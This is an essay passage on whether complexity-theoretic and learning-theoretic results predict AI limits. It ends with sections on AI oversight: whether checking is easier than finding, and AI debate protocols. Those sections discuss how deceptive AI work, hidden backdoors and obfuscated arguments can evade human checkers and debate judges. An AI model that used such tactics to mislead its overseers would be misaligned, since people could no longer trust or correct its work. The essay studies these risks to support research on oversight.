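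### Satisfiability

Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables makes a logical formula true. The formula is usually a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of several conditions to hold. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that SAT is NP-complete, meaning it is both in NP and NP-hard. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ assignments, so trying them all is infeasible even for *n* = 100.

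Modern solvers guess the value of a variable, work out what follows, and use any contradiction to rule out other assignments. Suppose a formula contains three rules: if *a* then *b*; if *a* and *b* then *c*; and not both *b* and *c*. A solver that guesses *a* is true must make *b* true and then *c* true, which breaks the third rule. So *a* must be false whatever the values of the other variables, which eliminates half of all assignments. In a large formula, the solver records thousands of such deductions as new rules so that it doesn't repeat the same dead ends.

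*The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Hecher, Fichte and colleagues, 2023) dates the breakthrough in SAT solving to around 2000 and reports that the technology now appears in all areas of technological innovation. Its uses include checking chip designs and software, and solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with millions of variables. Gwern quotes a 2012 paper by Jussi Rintanen, whose planning program translated the scheduling of satellite observations into a formula with 19.89 million variables and about 70 million clauses. The number of possible assignments has about six million digits. The program found a solution in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation, and never had to undo a guess. Moshe Vardi, as editor-in-chief of Communications of the ACM, wrote that NP-complete problems no longer seemed as intractable as they had in the early 1970s.

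Cook's theorem still holds, and solvers can still fail on much smaller formulas. For example, one formula states that 21 pigeons can fit into 20 holes with no two sharing a hole. This is obviously false, and the formula has only 420 variables. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that for formulas of this kind, the style of deduction described above needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. A solver that can count, or that can use the fact that the pigeons are interchangeable, finishes quickly. Random formulas with about 4.3 three-part clauses per variable are also hard at modest sizes, and nobody knows a comparable shortcut for them. Formulas for chips and timetables are easier because people build these from parts that interact in limited ways, so short deductions settle most of the problem.

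### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. In the 1990s theorists studied a simplified model in which each link of the chain is a bead on a grid. Some beads repel water, and the best fold brings as many of these as possible next to one another. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best fold on a three-dimensional grid is NP-hard, and Pierluigi Crescenzi and colleagues proved the same for a two-dimensional grid.

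In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 entered a blind competition to predict protein structures that laboratories had determined but not yet published. John Jumper and colleagues reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021) that its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

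The hardness proofs rely on sequences of beads constructed to encode a difficult puzzle. Natural selection filters out such sequences, because a protein that takes an astronomically long time to fold is useless to the organism. AlphaFold also uses information that the theorem leaves out. It learned from roughly 170,000 known structures, and it compares each new protein with related ones from other species. If two distant positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded shape. AlphaFold's accuracy drops when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare, which suggests that missing information limits it more than NP-hardness does. The theorem is also about finding the exact optimum, whereas a biologist who wants to know where a drug might bind can tolerate an error smaller than an atom.

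Naam had good reason to call some cases of folding exponentially difficult. The mistake was to expect that difficulty in the proteins biologists study.

### Training neural networks

A neural network's weights are the numbers that determine how strongly its neurons influence one another, and training means finding weights that give the right outputs for a set of examples. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988), Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a network with *n* inputs and only three neurons, two hidden and one output. Each neuron outputs one value if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold and another if it doesn't. They proved that deciding whether any weights fit all the examples is NP-complete. Other theorists later proved similar results for the types of neuron commonly used today.

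Developers now train networks with billions of weights by gradient descent. The method calculates how the error would change if each weight increased slightly, moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. It usually finds good weights, though it isn't guaranteed to find the best possible ones for every set of examples.

Making a network larger makes it easier to train, even though training three neurons is already hard. In the theorem the network is fixed and has almost no spare capacity, so weights that fit all the examples may not exist or may be extremely rare. A developer who can't fit the data with three neurons can use 3,000, and then many settings of the weights will work. Simon Du and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent brings the training error of a network with one hidden layer to zero if the layer is wide enough and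 no two inputs point in the same or opposite directions. Their proof requires a width far greater than anyone uses, so it only partly explains the success of real networks.

Blum and Rivest warned that people looking for a perfect training algorithm could not escape the difficulty by choosing simple networks, and they gave an example in which a more powerful representation makes training easier. Their reading of the theorem has held up much better than a forecast that neural networks would fail, which the paper's title might suggest but they did not make.

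### The claim that human-like AI cannot be learned

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious argument from hardness. It claims to prove formally that nobody can feasibly create human-like AI by learning from data. The paper imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has error-free records of human behaviour and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. She draws samples from a distribution *D*, each pairing a situation encoded in *n* bits with something a person might do in it. She must then find a program, within a given length limit, that behaves like a human.

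The program only has to choose a humanly possible behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would, by a margin of at least 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*. Dr. Ingenia may even fail most of the time, as long as her chance of success is not negligible. According to the "Ingenia Theorem", no polynomial-time method can achieve this if a standard conjecture slightly stronger than P ≠ NP is true.

The proof starts from a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. The input is a set of samples of *n*-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to tell which. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the samples several times and test the resulting programs on new samples. A program that did clearly better than chance would reveal the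 first case, and repeated failure would indicate the second. Her method would solve Hirahara's problem, so no such method can exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues infer from this that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even a coherent part of one such as language or perception. They call existing systems "decoys" and say further improvement will leave them "off by light-years". In a press release reproduced in ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible*, van Rooij calls the pursuit of human-level AI "a fool's errand", and Guest says there will never be enough computing power to achieve it through machine learning.

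Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, found that *D* changes meaning during the argument. It is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Dr. Ingenia's task, but in the proof it is whatever distribution Hirahara's problem supplies, which may have nothing to do with people. Human behaviour is highly structured. A person's chess moves, for example, obey the rules of chess, which rules out most conceivable distributions. A method could therefore learn human behaviour well but fail on Hirahara's samples, and then the proof would not work. If *D* can be any distribution, the theorem is correct but shows only that some functions are too hard to learn, which Leslie Valiant established in 1984.

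Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would imply that image recognition is intractable. Its mathematics stays the same if "human-like AI" is replaced by "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a collection whose standard test has 1,000 categories. But in 2012, a neural network included the right category among its five guesses for about 85 per cent of the test pictures. Five random guesses would include it half a per cent of the time.

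This objection is decisive against the proof as it stands. Guerzhoy considers whether the proof could be repaired by arguing that human behaviour contains hard functions, since a person with pencil and paper can carry out almost any algorithm. For example, nobody could learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key. But failing at that would hardly show that a system lacks human-like intelligence, and when people do carry out complicated algorithms, the intermediate steps or the program code may be in the training data. A repaired proof would also need a mathematical definition of "human-like". It would have to account for real learning methods favouring some patterns over others, which may suit them to human behaviour even if a blind search would be hopeless. The rebuttal appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the original paper.

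In a later workshop paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) adds an argument from evolution. If physical processes produced human minds on Earth, either producing such minds is tractable or something exponentially unlikely happened. This is a good reason to doubt that general intelligence is intractable in itself. It is weaker against the claim about learning, because evolution did not work by imitating recorded behaviour. Guerzhoy also credits van Rooij and colleagues with stating their argument formally, which allowed him to find the exact step that fails.

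The forecast is harder to test than the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues can attribute any apparent success to a weak test, because they write that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like is not testing it critically enough. Their claim that AI will be "wrong in exponentially many situations" could also be true of a system that is nearly always right. If each situation is described by 100 bits, a system that errs in 1% of them is wrong in more than 10²⁸ situations.

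Strict tests find mistakes that no person would make, and van Rooij and colleagues cite studies in which systems that had seemed humanlike no longer did under closer testing. Such results are good evidence that a system works differently from a human mind. They don't confirm the forecast, though, because the theorem's standard was only to do slightly better than chance, and a system can easily meet it while still making these mistakes.

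### Where hardness still binds

Computer scientists disagree about what hardness means in practice. Aaronson wrote in *NP-complete Problems and Physics* (2019) that for every practical person who finds it obvious that P ≠ NP "in real life", he meets another who finds the opposite equally obvious, often because SAT solvers work so well. Fortnow calls the present situation "Optiland", a world in which people can solve most of the NP problems that come up but codes remain unbroken. Cryptography needs problems that are hard on average, not just in the worst case, but Fortnow explains in *Rethinking Heuristica* (Computational Complexity, 2024) that solving many problems in practice is different from solving them easily on average. The instances people want to solve have structure, while cryptographers generate instances at random so that attackers have no structure to exploit.

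Other tasks remain hard for similar reasons. Describing the exact state of *n* interacting two-state quantum particles generally takes 2ⁿ numbers, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 particles. Approximations work for many molecules but fail for some important materials. Quantum computers may eventually help with this. Proving that an answer is the best possible can be far harder than finding a very good one. It can also be very hard to prove that a large neural network is safe on every input.

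These examples allow a more modest version of Adams's argument. If a scenario for catastrophe requires an AI to break a well-designed cipher, or to calculate the exact behaviour of a complicated new material without doing any experiments, hardness is a good reason to think that step unlikely. But an AI may have another way to reach the same end. Gwern points to the files that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, which describe how the US National Security Agency intercepted computers in the mail, tapped cables and obtained keys by legal order, so it seldom needed to solve the hard mathematical problem. Hard problems would therefore limit an AI only to the extent that the people, hardware and software around them are secure.

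## Learning theory and its forecasts about neural networks

Hardness results concern how long it takes to find good weights for a network. Learning theory studies two other ways a network can fail. There may be no weights that give the right answers, or the network may memorise its training examples and fail on new ones. Since the 1960s, people have used theorems from learning theory to forecast that neural networks would achieve little, or that no machine could learn in a general way.

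### Perceptrons

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to classify simple images. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes the Mark 1 machine as having a grid of 400 input units and 512 "association units", each connected to at most 40 inputs. An output unit fired if a weighted sum of the association units' signals exceeded a threshold, and only these weights changed during learning. If some set of weights classifies all the examples correctly, Rosenblatt's learning rule provably finds such a set after a finite number of corrections.

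In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT asked which tasks a perceptron could not solve with any choice of weights. One such task was parity, which means telling whether the number of lit squares in an image is odd or even. They proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one association unit receives signals from every square.

To see why, suppose a perceptron computes parity on *n* squares and none of its association units looks at more than *k* of them. Shuffling the squares doesn't change the parity, so we can average the perceptron's weighted sum over all shufflings and still get the right answer. This average depends only on the number of lit squares, *m*, and is a polynomial in *m* of degree at most *k*. It must be above the threshold for every odd *m* and below it for every even *m*, so it crosses the threshold *n* times as *m* goes from 0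 to *n*. A polynomial of degree *k* can do that at most *k* times, so *k* must be at least *n*.

Parity was therefore beyond the Mark 1, whose association units each received input from at most a tenth of the image. Extra layers remove this obstacle. Two units can detect whether exactly one of two signals is on. A deeper network can apply this test to pairs of squares, then to pairs of the results, and so on. Nine rounds are enough for 400 squares, and no unit receives more than three signals.

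Researchers already knew that more layers would help, but nobody had a good way to train multilayer networks. Minsky and Papert discussed these networks only briefly, and reported an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" without giving a proof. They called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem, and allowed that someone might discover a powerful learning theorem.

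Many readers nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end. By the late 1980s researchers were successfully training multilayer networks, and Papert (1988) wrote in *One AI or Many?* that he and Minsky had "really demonstrated something much less than this". He conceded that the book had misleadingly suggested that single-layer machines were central to the field, but pointed out that more than half of it was about what perceptrons can do.

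In the same essay, Papert made another such forecast. One of the new networks had needed 2,232 rounds of training to learn to tell whether two binary inputs differ. He complained that its supporters ignored the warning in *Perceptrons* that networks "scale very badly". He was right that no theory showed the small demonstrations would still work at a realistic size. But his evidence came largely from theorems about single-layer machines, and developers now train networks with billions of weights.

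The sociologist Olazaran interviewed many of the participants and found that they interpreted the mathematics very differently. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block accepted the parity theorem but did not consider it a criticism of a model of human perception, because nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. Bernard Widrow, who had led a rival project, said that Minsky and Papert had defined perceptrons so narrowly that they could prove the machines did nothing, while his own group was working with more complicated networks. Optimists also extended a theorem beyond its conditions. Block, for example, took the proof that single-layer machines can learn as a sign that more complicated ones might do something interesting.

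Olazaran concludes that rhetoric and resources settled the dispute, and that neither side's case was intrinsically superior. That seems too strong, since the theorems did settle what one type of machine could compute. But the dispute was mostly about whether this machine was representative of neural networks, which the theorems did not address.

The book also gets too much of the blame for the decline of the field. A group at the Stanford Research Institute gave up neural networks when its funding ran out in 1966 and built a robot instead. By the time the book appeared, Widrow had been applying his methods to antennas and telephone systems for several years. Nils Nilsson, a member of the Stanford group, gave the main reason in Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains*: nobody could work out how to train multilayer networks. Olazaran agrees that the crisis came before the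 book, which he calls the "last push", but adds that Minsky's arguments had been circulating since the late 1950s. The lack of a training method was a good reason to work on something else in 1966, but much weaker evidence that nobody would ever find one.

### More parameters than data

A model overfits when it matches the accidents of its training examples so closely that it does badly on new cases. For decades, students of statistics learned that this is likely to happen to a model with more adjustable parameters than examples. The rule has a basis in theory. Suppose a learner chooses from a finite collection of |H| models after seeing *n* examples, drawn independently from the same source as future cases. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the collection satisfies

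true error ≤ training error + √[(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*].

A larger set of models is more likely to contain one that does well on the examples by luck, so the bound gets weaker as |H| grows. For a network with 1.65 million weights, each stored in 32 bits, and 50,000 examples, the square root comes to about 19. The bound therefore guarantees nothing, because an error rate can't exceed 1.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) quotes a standard textbook's warning that a model with no training error "will typically generalize poorly". The same expectation is built into the word "overfitting", which people often use to mean both matching the data too closely and predicting badly as a result, as *Deep learning* (2021), a review of the theory, points out.

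*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested a network of this size on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The network classified every training image correctly. It still got 86 per cent of new images right with none of the standard precautions against overfitting that the paper compared, and up to 89 per cent with some of them.

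They then replaced the training labels with random ones, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled a truck. The same network again reached 100 per cent on the training images, this time by memorising them. On new images it scored 9.78 per cent, about the same as guessing. A larger network learned random labels for more than a million images in 1,000 categories with 95.2 per cent accuracy.

The second experiment shows that training can reach networks that memorise noise. This rules out a natural explanation of the first experiment, which is that training reaches only a small and simple part of the enormous collection of possible networks, and the classical bound would apply to that part. A bound that depends only on the size of the collection must also hold for random labels, where training error and true error differ by 90 percentage points, so it can't guarantee anything useful about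 real photographs.

None of this contradicts the classical theory. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain that a guarantee of good generalisation on every data source requires a simple collection of models. A learner without that guarantee can still do well on particular sources. The popular rule came from mistaking the lack of a guarantee for a prediction of failure, a mistake people also make with NP-hardness.

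In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to a pattern called double descent. As a model grows, its error on new cases first falls and then rises, as in the textbook account, until the model is just large enough to fit every training example. As it grows further, the error falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. At the peak, there may be only one way to fit all the examples, and the model's predictions have to swing wildly between examples to match the noise. A much larger model can fit them in many ways, and training tends to find a smoother one. Researchers can prove this for simple linear models, where gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest weights.

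The evidence was available long before deep learning became popular. Wilson traces double descent back to at least 1989 and reproduces it with linear models. He also fits data with a polynomial of order 150, adding a penalty that rises steeply for higher powers. If the points lie near a line, the fitted curve is close to a line, even though the polynomial is flexible enough to fit pure noise perfectly. The number of parameters matters less than which solution the method tends to select when many fit the data.

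Wilson therefore denies that deep learning requires a new theory of generalisation. A more general bound, also decades old, gives each model *h* a weight P(*h*) before anyone sees the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. The term ln |H| then becomes ln(1/P(*h*)) for the model that training finds. Equal weights give the original bound, but one can instead give more weight to models with short descriptions, halving the weight for each extra bit. With 50,000 examples, a network that compresses to 10,000 bits has a penalty of about 0.26, however many parameters it has. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels can't be compressed below about 166,000 bits, the information in the labels. Its penalty is more than 1, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee about its error on new data. Wilson reports that researchers used this approach in 2022 to show, with at least 95 per cent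 probability, that a network with millions of parameters misclassifies at most 16.6 per cent of CIFAR-10 images.

This is a good defence of the theory, with one qualification. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that such bounds are tight only if the trained network is compressible, and no theorem implies that networks trained on real data will be. The bound can certify a network after training, but nobody could have used it to predict that deep learning would succeed. The theory is therefore not to blame for the failed forecast, but it deserves no credit for the correct one.

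The old rule still has some use. Models near the peak of the double-descent curve do badly, as do large models with no preference for simple solutions. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) adds that fitting noise perfectly often does some harm in practice, though usually not much. Wilson points out that many large language models have fewer parameters than pieces of training data, so the rule never gave a reason to expect them to fail.

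### No free lunch

David Wolpert published the best-known "no free lunch" theorem in 1996. He proved that if every possible problem counts equally, all learning methods have the same average error on cases outside the training data.

Suppose each input consists of three bits, so there are eight inputs and 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them "yes" or "no". A learner sees the labels of five inputs. Eight of the 256 labellings agree with those five labels, one for each way of labelling the other three inputs. For each of those three inputs, four of the eight labellings give "yes" and four give "no". Whatever the learner predicts for them, it will be right half the time on average across the eight labellings.

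In his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet cited the theorem as proof that intelligence is always specialised and never general, because no method beats chance across all possible problems. This was one of his reasons for doubting that an AI could rapidly improve itself without limit.

The bridge assumption is that a general intelligence would have to handle all possible problems, weighted equally, and nearly all of those problems are noise. There are about a million 20-bit inputs and 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ possible ways to label them. Computer programs at least 4 per cent shorter than the full list of labels could produce fewer than one in 2⁴¹⁰⁰⁰ of these labellings. Weighting every labelling equally amounts to choosing the labels by tossing coins, which is close to what Zhang and colleagues did with their photographs. Their network then scored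 no better than chance on new images, as the theorem implies. It did well with real labels because these depend on what is in the picture.

The theorem also applies to human brains. If it shows that no AI can be general, then people aren't general either, and an AI could still outperform them at everything they do. If "general" instead means able to learn most of what people can learn, the theorem doesn't rule out a general AI.

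The theorem does establish that every successful learner has a bias that suits its problems. This would make broad competence unlikely if each field needed a different bias. Wilson argues that one bias can suit many different problems, so a single model can do well on all of them. He cites evidence that neural networks, especially large transformers, favour patterns with short descriptions and that real data tend to have such patterns.

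It is still unclear why this bias suits the world so well. Sterkenburg and colleagues think that calling the world simple explains little, partly because whether a pattern counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it. They suggest that people may introduce some of the simplicity when they collect and organise data, and that the explanation may differ from one field to another. If so, success with language and images is weaker evidence that learning will work in fields where nobody has prepared the data in this way. This is a reasonable caution to take from the theorem, but only experiments can settle how far learning will extend.

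### What the forecasts left out

The parity theorem covers one restricted design. The classical bound must hold for every possible source of data, and Wolpert's theorem gives every problem equal weight. None of these results describes the networks people later built, trained on the data they had. The facts that mattered most in practice were which solutions training tends to find and what patterns real data contain. The theorems include neither, so forecasters had to make assumptions about both, usually without noticing.

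## The claim that checking is easier than finding

The best-known optimistic argument borrowed from mathematics starts from the fact that solutions to NP problems are quick to check, even when they are hard to find. If the work of advanced AI systems is also easier to check than to do, people can oversee work they could never do themselves, because they only need to recognise a good result.

### Leike's version

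Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, built a plan on this idea. AI systems would do most of the alignment research, and people would concentrate on evaluating it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) calls "evaluation is easier than generation" a very general principle. He starts with the conjecture that P ≠ NP and adds everyday examples. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could not play in, shoppers can compare phones they could not build, and managers can assess employees in a fraction of the time the job takes.

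His most detailed example is the review of papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. By his estimate, writing a paper takes over 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12. Two committees that judged the same papers made the same decision on 77 per cent of them, a rate he calls "incredibly high". But the conference accepts only about a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each picked a quarter at random would agree on 62.5 per cent. Both committees may also miss the same flaw, so their agreement doesn't show that their decisions were accurate.

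Leike also lists exceptions. It is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a squiggle is your signature, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to tell whether an encrypted file contains one. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't measure the ingredients without a laboratory, and many supplements contain less than the label claims.

P ≠ NP gives this argument little support. If true, it means that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. The forecast depends on the assumption that the work people hand over to AI will be easy to check, and the support for that comes from the examples of football matches and phones.

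### Wentworth's objection and Christiano's reply

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, objected that, by definition, NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. The conjecture that P ≠ NP therefore can't show that checking is easy in general. As a counterexample, he pointed out that writing a program that halts is trivial, but no algorithm can check, for every program, whether it halts.

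Paul Christiano, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, replied that a customer can reject what he cannot check. A customer who asked for a program that halts and received one he couldn't judge would send it back and ask for another. The same policy works for other tasks, such as supplying a number that is the product of two large primes. Multiplying the primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to tell whether a given large number is such a product. Checking becomes easy if the supplier must also provide the primes.

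For a fixed yes-or-no question, checking can never be harder than finding in principle, because the checker can ignore the proposed answer and solve the problem independently. This rule doesn't apply to Wentworth's example, because the supplier chooses the program and the checker has to check whatever the supplier sends. Wentworth replied to Christiano that sending work back helps only when the checker has doubts about it. A deceptive supplier will look for flawed work that seems fine.

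Christiano granted that such flaws are hard to find, but thought that people can usually confirm them once someone points them out. After looking at entries to a contest for innocent-looking C programs that secretly misbehave, he judged that a layperson could recognise the tricks quickly after an explanation. Wentworth thought this was weak evidence, since people would seldom notice a flaw that was hard to confirm. He added that juries often go wrong even after a lawyer has pointed out the problems in the other side's case. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred. He noted that in software, an attacker can confirm a flaw by carrying out the attack.

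Christiano has the stronger argument about confirming flaws in software. But confirming some flaws doesn't show that none remain. Like the safety claims in Yao's theorem, the claim "this code has no security hole" may have no short proof, and although a single bad input would refute it, someone still has to find that input.

### Whether alignment research is easy to check

Wentworth and Christiano also disagree about checking in ordinary life. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, expects that most things in his house, from the keyboard to the fridge, have faults that make his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. He didn't know what to look for when he bought them, so the manufacturers had no reason to fix them. He expects work delegated to AI to go wrong in the same way, and puts the probability that Christiano is basically right about checking at approximately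 zero. He still thinks there is a significant chance that people will successfully hand most alignment work to AI.

One commenter reported the opposite experience, that research into popular products mostly reveals good design he had overlooked. Another pointed out that "which fridge is best for me in the long run?" isn't the kind of problem complexity theory studies. Nobody can write down a test that the right fridge would pass. Much of what people want from AI also lacks such a test, so theorems about P and NP do not apply to it.

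Leike argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, people would be in trouble even without AI, because a researcher who found a solution could not convince anyone else. His critics answered that a human proposal may contain honest mistakes, but nobody has optimised it to look sound. Leike accepts that deliberately deceptive work may be much harder to evaluate. For example, someone who controls only the random numbers in training can plant a hidden weakness in a model, and a reviewer who has never heard of the trick would pass the code. If the reviewer cannot safely run the code, rewriting it might be easier than finding the flaw.

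More recent writing treats alignment research as a mixture of work that is easy to check and work that is hard to check. *Can we safely automate alignment research* compares much of it to biology, physics and computer science, where experiments give regular feedback and people have judged results better than in philosophy or forecasting. On its alignment research blog, Anthropic distinguishes failures that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception and jailbreaks, from tasks where flawed human judgement could miss the errors of an AI doing research. Leike, who has since moved to Anthropic, was more optimistic than ever in January 2026. But *Alignment is not solved* (Leike 2026) reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", although his team spent much of 2025 on them. He expects people to understand the output of an AI that does research at human level, since alignment is their own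 field, but calls supervision beyond that level an unsolved problem.

Checking is easy when a measurement or a demonstration settles the question, but P ≠ NP doesn't help anyone tell which questions those are. Separating those questions from the rest is more useful than repeating that checking is easier than finding.

### Debate between AI systems

An obvious way to find hidden flaws is to have another AI system look for them. Leike (2023) explains in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people are bad at spotting bugs in a large program, but if a second model names a line and an input that makes it fail, they can check that one case. In an experiment at OpenAI, criticisms written by a model helped people find 50 per cent more flaws in summaries. But the second model may also be wrong or dishonest, so somebody has to check its criticisms.

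*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems through a game. Two systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Because the winner gains what the loser loses, training would reward each system for exposing the other's errors.

The mathematical support comes from a theorem about PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP and probably much more. One example is deciding who wins a game of Go with perfect play, on a board of any size and with a limit on the number of turns. There are exponentially many possible games, but a program can explore them one at a time and only has to remember the current one.

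Irving and colleagues model the human judge as a polynomial-time algorithm. If one system speaks and the judge checks what it says, they can settle questions of the form "is there an *x* that passes the test?", which make up the class NP. If an opponent may reply, they can settle "is there an *x* that no reply *y* defeats?" Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the questions they can settle. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the problem, optimal play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE.

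Suppose a judge wants to know how many primes there are below a million. The answer is 78,498, but Alice claims 78,499. The judge asks her how many lie in each half of the range. Her two numbers have to add up to her total, so at least one is false. She gives the correct 41,538 for the lower half and 36,961 for the upper half, which is one too many. Bob points to the upper half, Alice divides it again, and so on. After at most 20 halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has done some addition and one easy test. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false claim to point to.

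Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little the judge of a debate has to read. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every elementary step in a computation, and the other, Bob, names one step he says is wrong. For a computation of a billion steps, the judge reads 30 bits to learn which step Bob means and three more to check it. Alice still has to write a billion results, and the theorem allows both debaters unlimited computing power.

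Applying these theorems to the supervision of real AI systems requires several assumptions. The debaters must play optimally, so that Bob finds the false half whenever there is one. The judge must be reliable on the small questions at the end. The original claim must also break down into such questions. A count of primes does, but a claim about the best economic policy may not.

Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results as "analogies only". Their proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only experiments can show where this is true. They also worry about belief bias, people's tendency to accept an argument because they already like its conclusion. They take the theorem to suggest that a judge above some level of competence is good enough, but it doesn't show whether people reach that level.

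### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Problems first appeared with the assumption of optimal play. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics questions with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew contained an error, but neither could locate the error.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test proves that it has factors without revealing them. The dishonest debater nevertheless claims that it has none, and splits the claim into two halves, that no prime factor lies below some number *X* and that none lies above it. The honest debater knows that at least one half is false, but reliably picking a false half at every stage would amount to factoring the number, which nobody can do. If she guesses, the debate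 will almost certainly end at a number that isn't a factor, and the dishonest debater will win.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, because a judge could see that the honest argument is much simpler. The physics arguments worried them more. A dishonest debater would choose a subclaim that was probably true if his answer was right and had about an even chance of being true if his answer was wrong, and then defend that subclaim in the same way. After many rounds, he was either defending something true or had collected enough false assumptions to support anything. They found no reliable way to tell such arguments from long honest ones.

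Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only answers to problems in a class called MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that may use random numbers. Almost all the extra power of debate came from the debaters' unlimited computation, so dropping that condition removes most of the gain. A heuristic extension of the theorem would require the conclusion to weaken only slightly.

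In response, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed the rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false one and only gives each a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim she thinks Bob has misjudged and says whether his probability is too high or too low. She earns a reward proportional to his error, but only if she gets the direction right.

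Suppose Alice hides one false subclaim among ten and doesn't know which it is. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw among ten further subclaims, his error falls to about one point, and she earns very little.

The theorem has two parts. An honest estimator can, on average over the questions, hold a dishonest prover to a low reward without using vastly more computation than the prover does. An honest prover can win against any estimator if she can answer all the subclaims and her argument is *stable*. Stability means that if each subclaim has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the conclusion that most of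 them do still holds if a few studies turn out to be flawed, and ρ is 4. But one wrong step can invalidate a mathematical proof, so there ρ can be as large as the number of steps.

This is real progress on obfuscation, but the method has limitations. The bound on the estimator's effort includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ for an argument with *d* levels. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096, a weak training signal. If the only argument she can find is unstable, she loses even though she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake. They also leave open how to handle judges who make systematic errors and how to make the method work in practical training.

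An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers found the mistake, fixed it and became coauthors. The original authors evidently readily accepted that it was a mistake once they saw it, which fits Christiano's view, but they had missed it when they checked their own work.

### What experiments have found

Irving and colleagues ran the first test on images of handwritten digits. They trained a neural network to judge which digit an image showed from six randomly chosen pixels, and it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. Then an honest and a dishonest player, who could both see the whole image, each named a digit and took turns revealing a total of six pixels, which they could not misreport. The honest player won for 88.9 per cent of images. With four pixels, the judge was right 48.2 per cent of the time when the pixels were random, and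 the honest player won 85.2 per cent of the time when the players chose them. If the dishonest player did not have to name a digit in advance, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4 per cent with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four. The players searched thousands of continuations before each move and could consult the judge as they searched, so the experiment came close to meeting the assumption of optimal play.

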